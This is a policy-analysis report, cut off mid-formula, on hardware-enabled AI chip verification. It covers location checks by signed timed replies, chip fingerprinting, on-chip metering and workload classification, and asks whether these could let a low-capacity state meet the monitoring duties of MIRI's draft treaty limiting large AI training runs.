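# Hardware-enabled chip verification and the capacity a state needs to join an AI agreement

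## What a joining state must be able to do, and what chips might do for it

Hardware-enabled chip verification uses features built into AI chips to check remotely where the chips are and what work they do. AI chips here are data-centre processors made for training or running large AI models, such as Nvidia's H100. Researchers have proposed the technique both for enforcing US export controls and for international agreements that would limit the development of advanced AI.

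No such agreement is in force. The published proposals would require participating governments to know which chips are in their country, monitor what the chips do and act when something goes wrong. A government with no chip registry, no inspectors and few specialists might be willing to sign but unable to comply. If the chips could report on themselves, it might still be able to join.

### Why an agreement would work through chips

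Most proposals focus on the training of large models. Training sets a model's internal parameters by passing data through it, and the amount of computation is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic step on a chip. Regulators would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it, so the proposals use computation as a proxy for capability.

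Computation is also easier to regulate than data or algorithms, for three reasons given in Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Outsiders can detect large training runs because they need buildings and a lot of electricity. Sellers can refuse to supply the chips. Computation can also be measured in FLOP, so a rule can specify an amount.

The supply chain is also very narrow. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and TSMC, in Taiwan, fabricates almost all of the advanced logic in them. TSMC also dominates the packaging step that joins logic to memory, and *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) sees no alternative of comparable scale. Three firms (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make the high-bandwidth memory. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. China has an emerging supply chain of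 its own, but an ordinary country imports all its AI chips.

That helps a state with no records, since someone abroad has some. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owning company. It attributed 1.1 million of the remaining 4.5 million to China and the other 3.4 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknowns. A small state's chips are most likely in that last group. The facilities Epoch identified held just 15% of the chips, though it looked only for large ones.

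### A model text and an invented state

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) provide a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US organisation that wants to stop anyone building AI far more capable than humans until it is safe to do so. They concede that the political will for their agreement does not exist, and they call its numerical limits guesses. But the obligations are specific enough for their costs to be estimated, and the heaviest ones are not unique to MIRI's proposal. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, including this one. Seven have a chip location registry, seven have on-site inspectors, and only four include verification on the chip itself.

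The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly less than some near-frontier models were trained with in mid-2025. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need advance reporting and approval, and smaller runs need neither. Nobody can count operations on chips they don't know about, so the draft also regulates hardware. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, about $500,000 worth in 2025, must sit in a declared and monitored facility. This limit exempts hobbyists and is based on how long a secret training run would take on an undeclared cluster. At half of their peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so they would take a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴.

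Two bodies run the agreement. The Executive Council, which at first consists of the United States and China, makes decisions by consensus, and its members pay the regular budget. Under it, a Coalition Technical Body receives declarations and coordinates monitoring. All other states in the agreement are ordinary members, which have duties but no seat on the council.

Suppose a state has 2,000 H100s in three data centres: 1,200 in a commercial cloud facility, 600 at a telecoms company and 200 at a university. It manufactures no AI chips, and it has no chip registry and no law that mentions AI chips. It is a minor player in AI, but on the draft's assumptions its largest data centre alone could reach the prohibited 10²⁴ FLOP in under ten days. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably identify data centres only from about 10,000 H100-equivalents upwards, so other members could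 not count on finding any of the three that way. For a state of this size, the coalition would rely on sales records, informants and the state's own declarations.

### The duties of an ordinary member

The draft doesn't estimate how many staff this work would require. The closest comparison in its commentary is the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear plant. Anything more about staffing is inferred from the wording of the articles.

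A member must first make the limits binding in domestic law. Articles IV and VIII require it to ban oversized training runs and certain AI and chip research for everyone in its jurisdiction. Article IX also requires a domestic agency that keeps in touch with researchers working near the banned areas. The state therefore needs a statute that binds private companies, a list of the relevant researchers and organisations, and a few officials who can explain to laboratories what is banned. To implement the Chemical Weapons Convention, the United States passed an act and the Commerce Department wrote regulations. Outsiders, however, would make most of the technical judgements on individual runs. A run above 10²² FLOP needs written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, so the example state would have to obtain the code, the data and a FLOP estimate from the developer and give the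 Technical Body access to them, but would not have to assess them.

Declaring the chips takes more work. Within 120 days of the agreement's entry into force, each member must find every covered cluster, bring it into a declared facility and submit a register of chip types, quantities, locations, network connections and, where available, serial numbers. It must update the register at least every 90 days. It must also give 14 days' notice of any planned transfer and get the Technical Body's approval, even for a move within the same town. A broken chip counts as a working one until the Technical Body certifies its destruction. To do all this, a government needs the power to inspect the records of owners and distributors, enter premises and sometimes relocate private property. Scher and colleagues want clusters of under 1,000 H100-equivalents moved into larger facilities, where their owners would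 use them remotely, so the telecoms company and the university would probably both lose their machine rooms.

Counting the chips is fairly easy. Two thousand H100s fill about 250 eight-chip servers, which a few technicians could record in a week or two. Showing that there is no fourth hall requires investigators. The draft lets a state enlist outside help with the search, and its appendix allows more time than Article V does, giving two years to find the smallest clusters.

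Article VI bars members from selling or transferring AI chips unless the Technical Body authorises and tracks the deal, with a presumption of approval for deals between members and of refusal for all others. The example state exports no chips of its own, but chips made elsewhere could easily pass through it. To control that trade, it would need a licensing law, customs officers with the power to hold a shipment, someone who can recognise an AI server in a crate, and import records that match the register. The article also restricts sales to non-members of other chips made on a 28-nanometre process or better, a huge class that includes the processors in ordinary laptops and phones.

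Article VII provides for continuous verification at declared sites through resident staff, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, declared workloads that the Technical Body can have rerun, and on-chip mechanisms such as remote deactivation. If these methods cannot show what the hardware is doing, it must be switched off. At the nuclear ratio, three data centres would need six resident inspectors, who would presumably come from the coalition. Article X adds challenge inspections at suspected sites, up to 20 a year in any one country, with access within 24 hours of the council's call. The host's own work is legal and clerical. It would need to pass a law that lets foreign officials into private buildings over the owner's objection, issue visas at a day's notice, supply site plans and access logs, and provide escorts who know what the visitors are allowed to see.

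Responding to complaints may be the hardest duty for a state with few officials. If another member claims that the cloud facility ran a prohibited job last weekend, Article XI gives the state 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. The state needs someone on duty, an operator that has kept usage logs, the power to demand those logs, and an engineer who can work out from them what the machines were doing.

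Finally, a joining state must be able to punish violations. Article IX calls for penalties severe enough to deter them, which requires investigators who can preserve technical evidence, and prosecutors and courts that can understand it. Members must also protect whistleblowers from retaliation, give them a confidential way to report and offer them asylum. If the council finds a violation, it can order extra monitoring, require a country to give up hardware, call for sanctions or, in the extreme case, recommend "protective actions", a term that covers sabotage and military strikes on AI hardware.

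A state that cannot meet the duties stands to lose its AI chips whether it signs or not. The draft reserves covered clusters for members, and non-members face a presumption of refusal when they try to buy chips. A member that leaves must give 12 months' notice and either hand over its clusters or make them permanently inoperable.

### The argument in five premises

Self-reporting chips would let the example state join only if all of the following hold:

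1. Monitoring work is what keeps low-capacity states out.
2. Chips can do that work.
3. The chips' reports can be trusted even where no capable authority guards the chips.
4. Once the chips do the monitoring, little work is left for the state.
5. The state can accept the dependence on chip vendors and foreign governments that this creates.

Nobody seems to have made this argument directly, but several writers on treaty verification and export control come close. *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, from the news site Transformer, presents location checks as a way to make up for the limited resources of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that enforces export controls. This applies the same reasoning to a rich state. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, Tao Burga of the Institute for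 Progress says that such checks would let exporters ship more chips to "semi-trusted" countries. The United Nations science brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) suggests that an accepted way of verifying developers' claims could help spread AI technology and its benefits around the world. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, discusses a US bill to require security features on exported chips and asks whether embedded technical controls can substitute for institutional enforcement.

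The last of these is almost the right question, but it is easier to answer for export controls than for a treaty. When BIS checks a chip's location, BIS does the enforcing and the importing country need not do anything. A treaty member has promised to act itself, so the example state would still need a statute and a prosecutor even if a chip's location signal saved an American official a trip.

Premise 1 is the least examined of the five. Scher and colleagues treat joining as a matter of incentives: pressure from two superpowers, access to chips, and sanctions for states that stay out. None of their fifteen articles sets an entry test, so the example state could sign and be in breach on day 121. The premise holds only if the prospect of that breach deters governments from signing or makes other members unwilling to admit them. The evidence would come from comparable treaties, particularly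 which states joined late, which never filed the declarations they owed, and what reasons they gave. If governments mostly stay out because they dislike the terms, such as a council of two with vetoes, better chips will not bring them in.

Premise 2 is an engineering question, so working prototypes would be stronger evidence than designs. Chips already look closer to verifying their location than to reporting how they are used. The think tank IAPS, in *Location Verification for AI Chips*, judges that software which estimates a chip's position from signal delays is feasible and fairly cheap in the near future. Ansari rates 20 hardware mechanisms for readiness and finds that those a treaty most needs, such as on-chip metering of computation, are the least mature. He cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and four more years for the new chips to spread. Scher and Thiergart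 (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, likewise say that most verification methods need years of research first. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, are more hopeful and think that states could verify rules on data-centre AI within a few years if they made a serious effort. But one of their schemes relies on special-purpose equipment installed in data centres and on a separate, mutually verified facility for checking. Someone would have to install and maintain these, which is a problem if the aim is to spare the host state that work.

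Trust, the subject of premise 3, depends on how well the hardware resists attackers who have physical access to it and plenty of time. MIRI's *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's work warns that current security measures are not designed to stop a well-resourced attacker from extracting a chip's private key and using it to fake the chip's location. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) adds that, as of early 2025, little or no research dealt with chip makers, cloud companies and users all colluding with a government against the verifier. Both concerns involve a capable state that cheats, whereas the example state's government may be honest but fail to notice what happens in the cloud company's data hall. For that state, testing the hardware against attacks by a criminal group or a determined owner would be more informative than testing it against an intelligence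 agency, unless a foreign agency uses the country as a hiding place.

To check premise 4, we can go through the list of duties and strike out those a chip could take over. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, have done part of this for an ambitious design in which a secure processor attached to each AI chip can attest to what the chip does. They still want a registry and random on-site inspections. They say the registry could be dropped only if the devices were perfectly tamper-proof, if they could always block a violation so that nobody needed punishing, and if chips without the mechanism were no longer a concern. They think all three conditions are very unlikely to hold when governments first rely on such devices. The third already fails in the example state, whose 2,000 chips were built without the mechanism. Koopmanschap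 and Barten note that such chips would mostly come under an agreement through declarations that members make on entry, and the state is badly equipped to write one.

Laboratory results cannot settle premise 5, because the state decides what is acceptable. The useful evidence is who holds the signing keys, who receives the reports, what a vendor can change in an update, and what governments in this position have accepted before. Aarne and Petrie suggest that two rival blocs could reduce the trust required by each supplying a security processor for the same device. Neither bloc could then exploit a hidden weakness in its own processor, and a country outside both could rely on the result as long as it believed the two would not collude. Under MIRI's draft, the two rivals would be the two governments on the Executive Council.

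## Location verification: checking where a chip is

Nvidia has built an optional software update that could indicate which country an AI chip is in, according to a Reuters story in The Standard, *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*. The software relies on signal delays, a method that Asher Brass and Onni Aarne proposed for AI chips in a 2024 paper for IAPS. Later designs build on theirs. Brass and Aarne intended the method for export enforcement. A regulator would use the results to find missing chips and decide where to send investigators. They estimated that a system would cost less than $1 million to set up.

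### Timing a signed reply

The method starts with a private key, a long secret number stored in the chip's hardware. The chip can use this key to sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm which chip signed it. Nvidia's recent data-centre chips, including the H100, already hold such keys for confidential computing, a mode that keeps data encrypted while the chip works on it. The example state's 2,000 chips would therefore need new software but no new hardware.

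A landmark server (a trusted computer at a known place) sends the chip a random number it has never used before and starts a clock. The chip signs the number with its key and returns it. The server then stops the clock and checks the signature. The chip's owner cannot prepare the answer in advance because the number is random, and cannot have another machine next to the server reply instead because signing requires the chip's key.

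No signal travels faster than light, which turns the time into a distance. If the chip is at distance d, the challenge and the reply together cover at least 2d. With t for the round-trip time and c for the speed of light, 2d ≤ c·t, or

d ≤ c·t/2

Light travels about 300 km per millisecond in a vacuum, so each millisecond of round-trip time allows for at most 150 km between the server and the chip. Light in optical fibre travels at about two-thirds of that speed, which lowers the limit to about 100 km. The chip must therefore be inside a circle centred on the server, with a radius equal to this limit multiplied by the round-trip time in milliseconds.

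The circle is always larger than it needs to be because cables bend, routers hold packets in queues, and the chip takes time to sign. None of these delays can make the circle too small. An owner who wants to cheat can't make it too small either, because he can delay a reply but can't sign a number before it arrives. The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* points out that added delay enlarges the area where the chip could be, and that an unusually large area is itself a reason for suspicion.

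Response times can show that a chip is close to a server, but not that it is far from one. Showing that a chip is outside China therefore requires a quick response to a server somewhere else. Using several servers narrows down the location, since the chip must be inside the circle that each response time sets around its server.

Using 100 km per millisecond is less secure than using 150, the vacuum figure, because it assumes that the signal spent the whole trip in fibre. Some stock traders already pay for microwave links that run at nearly the full speed of light. The fibre figure is probably good enough for a regulator who only wants leads, but a treaty body that expects a well-funded cheat should use the vacuum figure and accept a circle with more than twice the area. With either figure, the circles are wrong if someone moves the landmark server or tampers with its clock.

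GPS signals often can't get through the walls of a data centre, as AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains, and they are too easy to fake. A GPS receiver works out its position from the signals around it, so an owner who controls the building can make it report the wrong place by surrounding it with false signals. The delay method doesn't rely on such a report, because the verifier measures the delay itself.

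### Two replies to a server in Singapore

If a landmark server in Singapore gets a correctly signed reply from a chip after 2 milliseconds, the chip is within 300 km, or within 200 km if the signal travelled by fibre. Even the 200 km circle includes the Malaysian state of Johor, the Indonesian island of Batam and part of the Sumatran coast. The 300 km circle reaches well into Sumatra and ends just short of Kuala Lumpur.

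Country-level location is often good enough for export controls. Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress told Reuters that it is enough to separate the chips that are probably fine from those that deserve an investigation. El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026) reports that on 1 October 2026 US authorities arrested a man accused of sending more than $300 million worth of AI servers to China with paperwork for Malaysia and Singapore. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is almost 2,000 km from Singapore, so a chip there could not answer a query from Singapore in under 13 milliseconds. A 2-millisecond reply would have shown that the servers were outside China, whether they were in Singapore or just across the strait in Malaysia.

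Now suppose the reply takes 150 milliseconds, which is ordinary between continents. The vacuum bound is then 22,500 km, which rules out nowhere because no two points on Earth are more than about 20,000 km apart. The fibre bound of 15,000 km rules out most of South America and some of its surroundings, on the far side of the globe from Singapore, but no part of China. Under the vacuum bound, any reply slower than about 133 milliseconds gives no evidence of the chip's location, though it still shows that the chip exists and is switched on.

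Better servers can improve the accuracy of location checks only up to a point. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) put that accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km) at best. The Johor Strait, which separates Singapore from Malaysia, is about one kilometre wide at its causeway, so a location check could not reliably show which country a chip near the causeway is in.

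The draft treaty requires far more than that, because it controls moves even within one town. Someone in the example state could drive three eight-chip servers from the cloud company's hall to a warehouse across the city and plug them in again. The 24 chips would then be an undeclared cluster above the 16-chip limit, which is a clear breach, but they could still answer every challenge from inside the same 32 km circle. A landmark server in the cloud company's own building wouldn't solve this, because a few kilometres of fibre add only hundredths of a millisecond, which ordinary variation in how fast the chips and the network respond could easily hide.

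### Slow routes and missing cables

The size of the circle depends on how far away the nearest landmark is and what route the signal takes. In a state with little capacity, the landmark is likely to be farther away and the route less direct. The route can matter more than the distance.

If a chip is in Accra and a landmark server is in Lagos, about 400 km away, a reply over a direct fibre could arrive in little more than 4 milliseconds. The circle of possible locations would then cover a few countries in West Africa. But networks in neighbouring African countries have often exchanged their traffic in Europe because they had no direct connection. If the chip's network and the server's network meet only in London, each message travels about 5,000 km north and then 5,000 km back south. The round trip then takes at least 101 milliseconds, even though the chip is still in Accra and nobody has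 cheated. If the verifier assumes that signals travel at the speed of light in fibre, the circle now has a radius of 10,100 km and reaches into western China. If it assumes the speed of light in a vacuum, the circle contains all of China.

Many Pacific islands depend on one or two undersea cables, with satellites as a backup. A signal relayed through a geostationary satellite, about 36,000 km up, needs at least 477 milliseconds for the round trip, which is several times too slow to locate a chip. In January 2022, a volcanic eruption cut Tonga's only international cable, which took about five weeks to repair. A similar break in a country with the same setup would cause all its AI chips to stop responding to location checks at the same time.

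The method is weakest where it would help most, at least if the landmarks stay near the big data centres that already exist. Fixing this costs little, because a landmark is just one server. If the treaty body put one in the example state's capital and connected it to the same internet exchange as the three data centres, the signals would never leave the city, and the detour through London would no longer matter. During a cable break, the server could keep sending challenges and store the signed, timed replies until the link came back. Data centres also tend to have better connections than the homes and offices around them. Before anyone signed a treaty, an engineer could measure the reply times from the three sites in an afternoon, which would be more useful than relying on a continental average.

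Looking after the landmark server is harder. In a country with few suitable buildings, the obvious host is the cloud company whose chips the landmark is supposed to check. Someone independent would have to seal the server and visit it occasionally, or other landmarks would have to confirm its position from abroad, over the same slow routes the local landmark was meant to replace. The chips can't do this work, though it is a small job compared with staffing an inspectorate.

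How much a wide circle weakens verification also depends on geography. A 1,000 km circle around a remote island may contain only ocean and a few other islands with no data centres, but the same circle around a landlocked state with six neighbours contains many places where a smuggler could take a chip.

### Recognising a chip without its key

A timed reply locates whatever device holds the key, so someone who extracted the key from a chip could put it in a cheap decoy near the landmark and ship the chip abroad. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel (2026) tried to remove this weakness by identifying the chip from small manufacturing differences in its hardware, so that there is no stored secret to steal.

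The test identifies an AI chip by the order in which its many parallel processing blocks update a shared counter. In each block, one thread at a time waits for a short random delay, then adds one to the counter and records the value it found there. This order varies from chip to chip, so the values recorded over many rounds form a fingerprint. A starting number, the seed, determines the delays and which threads take part, and each seed produces a different fingerprint from the same chip. The verifier records fingerprints for many seeds before the chip is sold. Later it sends one of those seeds as the challenge and never uses that seed again, so a cheater can't reuse an old answer.

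Tee and Happel rented 24 Nvidia H200s through a cloud marketplace and ran the test ten times on each chip with each of two seeds, for a total of 480 runs. They registered the fingerprints from eight of every ten runs, then tried to identify the chip behind each of the other two by finding the closest registered fingerprint. A single run identified the correct chip 98.8% of the time (95% confidence interval 97.3% to 99.5%), and the better match from a pair of runs was correct every time (98.5% to 100%). They also tried 16 seeds on eight of the chips and found that different seeds produced clearly distinct fingerprints.

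That is a good result for a first attempt, but it covers only 24 chips. If the 1.2% error rate held for the example state's 2,000 chips, each round of single checks would misidentify about 24 of them. The real rate could be higher because a larger group contains more near-matches. Tee and Happel expect to need more fingerprints per chip at that scale. They have not yet shown that a fingerprint still identifies its chip after transport, a power cycle, a hot summer or several years of use. No one has yet seriously attacked the method, for example by simulating a chip well enough to predict its responses.

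The experiment also tested identity, not location, and the two are hard to combine. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds. If all of that were travel time, the chip could be 435,000 km away, further than the Moon. The verifier therefore has to subtract the expected computation time, and the accuracy of the location depends on how precisely it knows that time. Tee and Happel warn that an owner might speed up the calculation, perhaps by overclocking the chip, and use the time saved to hide a move. A 1% speed-up would save 29 milliseconds, more than the roughly 26 milliseconds light in fibre needs to travel from Singapore to Shenzhen and back.

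It doesn't obviously help to split the check into a fast signed reply that establishes location and a slow fingerprint that establishes identity. A thief with the extracted key could send the signed reply from a decoy in Singapore and forward the fingerprint test to the real chip in Shenzhen. Fingerprinting needs a much shorter test, or a computation that nobody can speed up, before it can replace keys in a location check.

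Registration would also be difficult for the example state, because it is supposed to happen before sale and the state's chips are already installed. Someone trustworthy would have to be present when the first fingerprints were taken. After that, the burden is light. A weekly check for five years would use 260 seeds, and recording eight runs for each seed would occupy a chip for less than two hours.

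### Pings compared with inspections

CSET's Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen made the most systematic comparison of the alternatives, which Feldgoise describes in Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026). They assessed whether physical, mail-in and video inspections, inventory software and several kinds of automatic geolocation were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and timed pings met all four criteria. GPS failed on security, as did guessing a chip's location from the networks it connects to.

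They then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare how many diverted chips the two remaining methods, pings and inspections, would find per dollar. Inspections did not find more per dollar than pings in any scenario. CSET still recommends adding a small number of inspections, and Feldgoise told Tavenner that pings have serious limitations.

These results apply only partly to a treaty. The simulations concern export enforcement, where the inspector is typically an American official on a foreign trip. If the example state had an inspector living in its capital, each visit would presumably cost less. The comparison also concerns diverted chips, which somebody exported, recorded and then lost track of, so it doesn't cover finding chips that were never recorded.

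Chips that don't respond are a bigger limitation than inaccurate location estimates. A chip cannot answer a challenge if it is switched off, broken, stored as a spare, or behind a misconfigured firewall, and the server cannot distinguish these cases from theft. Some data centres also keep their machines off the internet for security. The CAIS Action Fund's *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act*, which argues for a US bill to require location checks, says that periodic on-site audits could cover those cases.

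A rich regulator can choose whether to investigate a chip that doesn't respond to a location check, but a treaty member would have to, because the draft treaty requires it to account even for broken chips. If 1% of the example state's chips were not responding at any time, someone would have to find 20 chips across three buildings and read the serial numbers off their circuit boards. A technician could do this in a day or two, but would have to work for someone other than the chips' owner, or the state would simply be repeating the owner's claims.

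### Is tracking a mirage?

In *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, Joseph Hoefer (2025) rejects location tracking altogether. He argues that real-time tracking is not feasible at scale because chips sit inside servers within layers of opaque infrastructure, and owners could route pings through proxy networks or disable them fairly easily. In his view, honest companies would pay for an unproven system and report false alarms while smuggling continued. He also thinks hackers would target the system and could learn where sensitive hardware is.

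Hoefer's proxy argument applies to systems that infer location from an internet address, which a proxy can disguise, but it fails against timed, signed replies. A proxy near the landmark doesn't have the chip's key, so it has to forward the challenge to the chip and wait for an answer, which delays the reply. Hoefer is right that owners can disable the checks. The chip then stops replying, but this only counts against the owner if someone is prepared to investigate, so owners in a state without inspectors may well face no consequences.

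Evidence that has appeared since he wrote weakens his case on feasibility. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocate, points to working prototypes on Nvidia chips. Nvidia now has its own product, Fleet Intelligence. By November 2026 it was planning to require location checks from cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips, though Voltgrid News could find no start date. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, publicly called the bill's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But according to Bot Mutiny's *Nvidia Chip Tracking* (2026), Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia had privately said it could do what the bill requires. Nvidia did not reply to the magazine's questions. Foster's memory of a private conversation is weak evidence compared with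 the software Nvidia went on to build, though nobody has yet shown that the software works on millions of chips whose owners don't want it to work.

Hoefer's best argument is that a chip's location doesn't show who is using it or for what. A chip in Singapore, he writes, could be running cloud services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China, and even perfect location data would be the same in both cases. He concludes that governments should look at who buys chips and what they do with them. For a treaty that limits training runs, he is right that location is not enough, but it is still useful. The example state would need to know that its 1,200 cloud chips are still in the country before it could ask what they were used for last weekend.

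### The list behind the check

Each successful check shows that a particular key answered from within a particular circle. Judging whether that location is permitted also requires a record of where the chip is allowed to be, which the chip does not contain. Brass and Aarne recognized this in 2024 and said that their scheme would work best alongside a central chip registry.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* divides the work into two stages. First, somebody has to locate the chips, through declarations backed by physical inspections or by monitoring the factories that make them. After that, the verifier only has to keep them under observation, using either security cameras or location checks. The delay method applies only to the second stage, so people would still have to compile the first list. In the example state, the method could handle much of the register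 update due every 90 days by confirming that the 2,000 listed chips are still in or near the capital. It would also save the coalition some visits.

A server sends challenges only to chips it knows about, so a chip that nobody registered never fails a check. The vendor could narrow this gap for new hardware because it knows the public key of every chip it makes. If it enrolled all of them at the factory, an unregistered chip would show up as a key with no recorded response, which would put an upper limit on how many chips could be hidden. But the server can't draw a circle for a chip that has never responded, so the missing chip could be in the example state, in a neighbouring country or in a container at sea. To find it, someone would have to trace the shipment from the sales records.

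## Usage attestation: checking what a chip is used for

A location check could not help the example state's government answer a complaint about what the cloud company's chips ran last weekend. For that, someone needs usage attestation, meaning signed reports from the hardware about the work it has done. A report of this kind might answer any of four questions:

- Which software is loaded on the chip?
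- How much computation has the chip done?
- Was it training a model or serving one (using a finished model to answer requests)?
- If the owner declared a training run, is that the run that took place?

Each question needs its own technique, and answering one does not necessarily answer the others. For example, a chip can run approved software and still take part in a banned training run.

### Which software is loaded

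The H100 already supports usage checks through remote attestation, which relies on the same kind of hardware-held key as a location check. When the chip starts up, a process called secure boot checks the signature on its firmware, the low-level software that controls it, and loads only firmware that Nvidia has signed. A protected area of the chip, which even the server's owner should not be able to read or change, then computes a hash of the loaded software, a short string that changes completely if anyone alters a single character of the input. When a verifier sends a challenge, the chip signs the challenge together with the hash, and the verifier checks the hash against a list of approved versions.

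If nobody has extracted the key, the verifier now knows which firmware is running. But the same firmware can run a weather forecast or train a language model, so this shows very little about what the chip is used for. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes approved software that would write a signed certificate for every job, identifying the code and data that went into it. Secure boot would prevent the owner from switching to software that leaves jobs out. A limited version of these certificates already exists as open-source code. The harder problem is recognising models and data in a chip's memory when the owner has deliberately obscured them.

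Large jobs are also difficult to check. Ansari, relying on a 2025 report, says that the H100's protected mode did not yet work for jobs spread over several chips, and that Nvidia had suggested its next generation would support them. New hardware would not help a state that already owns H100s.

### How much computation the chip has done

On-chip metering would keep a running count of a chip's operations. The H100 already has counters for arithmetic, memory traffic and data sent to other chips. Nvidia built them for debugging, and software can reach them through the firmware, so Ansari considers them the weakest basis for a meter if the chip's owner wants to cheat. They might be enough if cloud companies cooperate with the regulator.

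A sturdier design, by James Petrie, scatters thousands of small security circuits across the chip. Each circuit holds an allowance that shrinks as the chip works, and each controls a piece of logic that the chip needs to function. One circuit uses about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 circuits would use 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. Ansari suspects that 40,000 is too few once designers add protection against attackers who disturb the power supply or use it to work out the key. As of April 2026, nobody had fabricated the design, so no physical copy had been tested against attack.

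Even with a perfect meter on every chip, the treaty's Technical Body could not tell from the readings alone whether the chips had worked separately or together. At the speed the draft assumes, one H100 performs about 1.7 × 10²⁰ operations in a 48-hour weekend. Each meter would therefore show less than 2% of the 10²² FLOP approval threshold, although 58 chips working together would be enough to cross it. The readings would be the same whether 1,200 customers had rented one chip each and stayed far below the threshold, or one customer had used all 1,200 for a single run of 2 × 10²³ FLOP, 20 times the threshold.

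The count also has to carry over from one job to the next. Five such weekends, each continuing from the model saved at the end of the previous one, would exceed the 10²⁴ FLOP threshold for the outright ban. Ansari cites a calculation that the training of BLOOM, a language model that took 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP, could be passed off as 58 separate jobs of 10²² FLOP each.

To interpret the readings, someone must know which chips worked together, for whom, and whether they were continuing earlier work. The cloud company's billing and scheduling records contain most of this information. Ansari counts such records among the mechanisms regulators could use today, but the company writes them itself.

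### Whether the work was training or serving

Workload classification uses a program that learns typical patterns of power draw, temperature and memory use, then estimates how likely it is that a chip is training a model. The program has no access to the model or the data, so it relies on differences in how training and answering requests use the chip. For example, a model answering a request makes one forward pass through its parameters. Training on the same text also requires a backward pass, which calculates how to adjust each parameter and takes about twice as much computation, so training uses roughly three times the energy.

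The best evidence comes from *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026). Once a second, Rahman and Tajdari sampled nine readings that Nvidia's chips already provide, recording 1,404 runs on nine kinds of chip, including the H100. Their classifier was right 98.2% of the time across all the runs, which included disguised training. They built the disguises themselves, in 20 families over five rounds, and retrained the classifier after each round.

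A treaty body would worry most about a disguise it had never seen. To test this, Rahman and Tajdari withheld one family of disguises at a time from the classifier's training. The classifier detected the withheld disguises 95.2% of the time on average, excluding those designed with knowledge of its inner workings, which it detected only 43% to 87% of the time. It detected training spread over several chips at least 99.6% of the time, which is encouraging because a single H100 would need almost four months to reach 10²² FLOP. However, the largest test used eight chips, and Rahman and Tajdari designed both the attacks and the defence.

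These results supersede part of what earlier reviews concluded. In April 2026, Ansari wrote that nobody had systematically tested classification against deliberate evasion. In 2025, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* ranked classification as only a supplement to better methods, partly because the result is too coarse to enforce a rule against particular kinds of training. That reason still holds. If the university in the example state trains small models all day, the classifier will correctly flag its chips as training, even though no run comes near the threshold.

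False alarms would also take time to investigate. The classifier mistook other work for training in 3.06% of cases. If that rate held for the cloud company's 1,200 chips while all of them were serving models, about 37 would be wrongly flagged as training at any moment. A regulator could demand stronger evidence before raising an alarm, but it would then miss more real training.

The method depends on genuine readings, but an owner who controls the server's software can return invented numbers. Rahman and Tajdari therefore say the hardware must protect the readings at their source, sign them and attest to the classifier itself. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoid the problem by measuring from outside. They clamped a probe around the power cables of one H200 and made 930 five-second recordings of ordinary work, covering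 17 language models and 25 tasks unrelated to AI. Their classifier separated training, serving and other work with 97% accuracy on models that were not in its training data.

They also tried four disguises, which slowed training by 28% to 69%. They tested a classifier on each disguise after training it on the other three. It caught three of the disguises at least 99% of the time, but the fourth only 48% to 88% of the time. An extra rule raised that to 98% or more, though Gargiulo and Kulp wrote the rule with that disguise in mind. Nobody has yet repeated the experiment on a second chip. For the example state, the larger drawback is that trust in the method depends on somebody fitting the probes, protecting them and probably keeping watch on site, which is the kind of work the state hoped to avoid.

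### Whether the declared run took place

A developer may declare one training run and carry out another. To catch this, a verifier can repeat parts of the declared run and compare the results. Ansari describes a version proposed by the researcher Yonadav Shavit in 2023, which works as follows:

1. During training, the chip's firmware saves a snapshot of the model's parameters at intervals and sends a hash of each snapshot to a server that the verifier trusts.
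2. Afterwards the developer hands over the code, the data and the snapshots.
3. The verifier checks the snapshots against the stored hashes, so the developer cannot rewrite the history of the run.
4. The verifier picks some segments at random, starts from the snapshot at the beginning of each, trains on the declared data and checks whether the result matches the next snapshot.

Sampling keeps this affordable. If a fraction p of the segments is false and the verifier checks k of them, the chance of finding at least one false segment is

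1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

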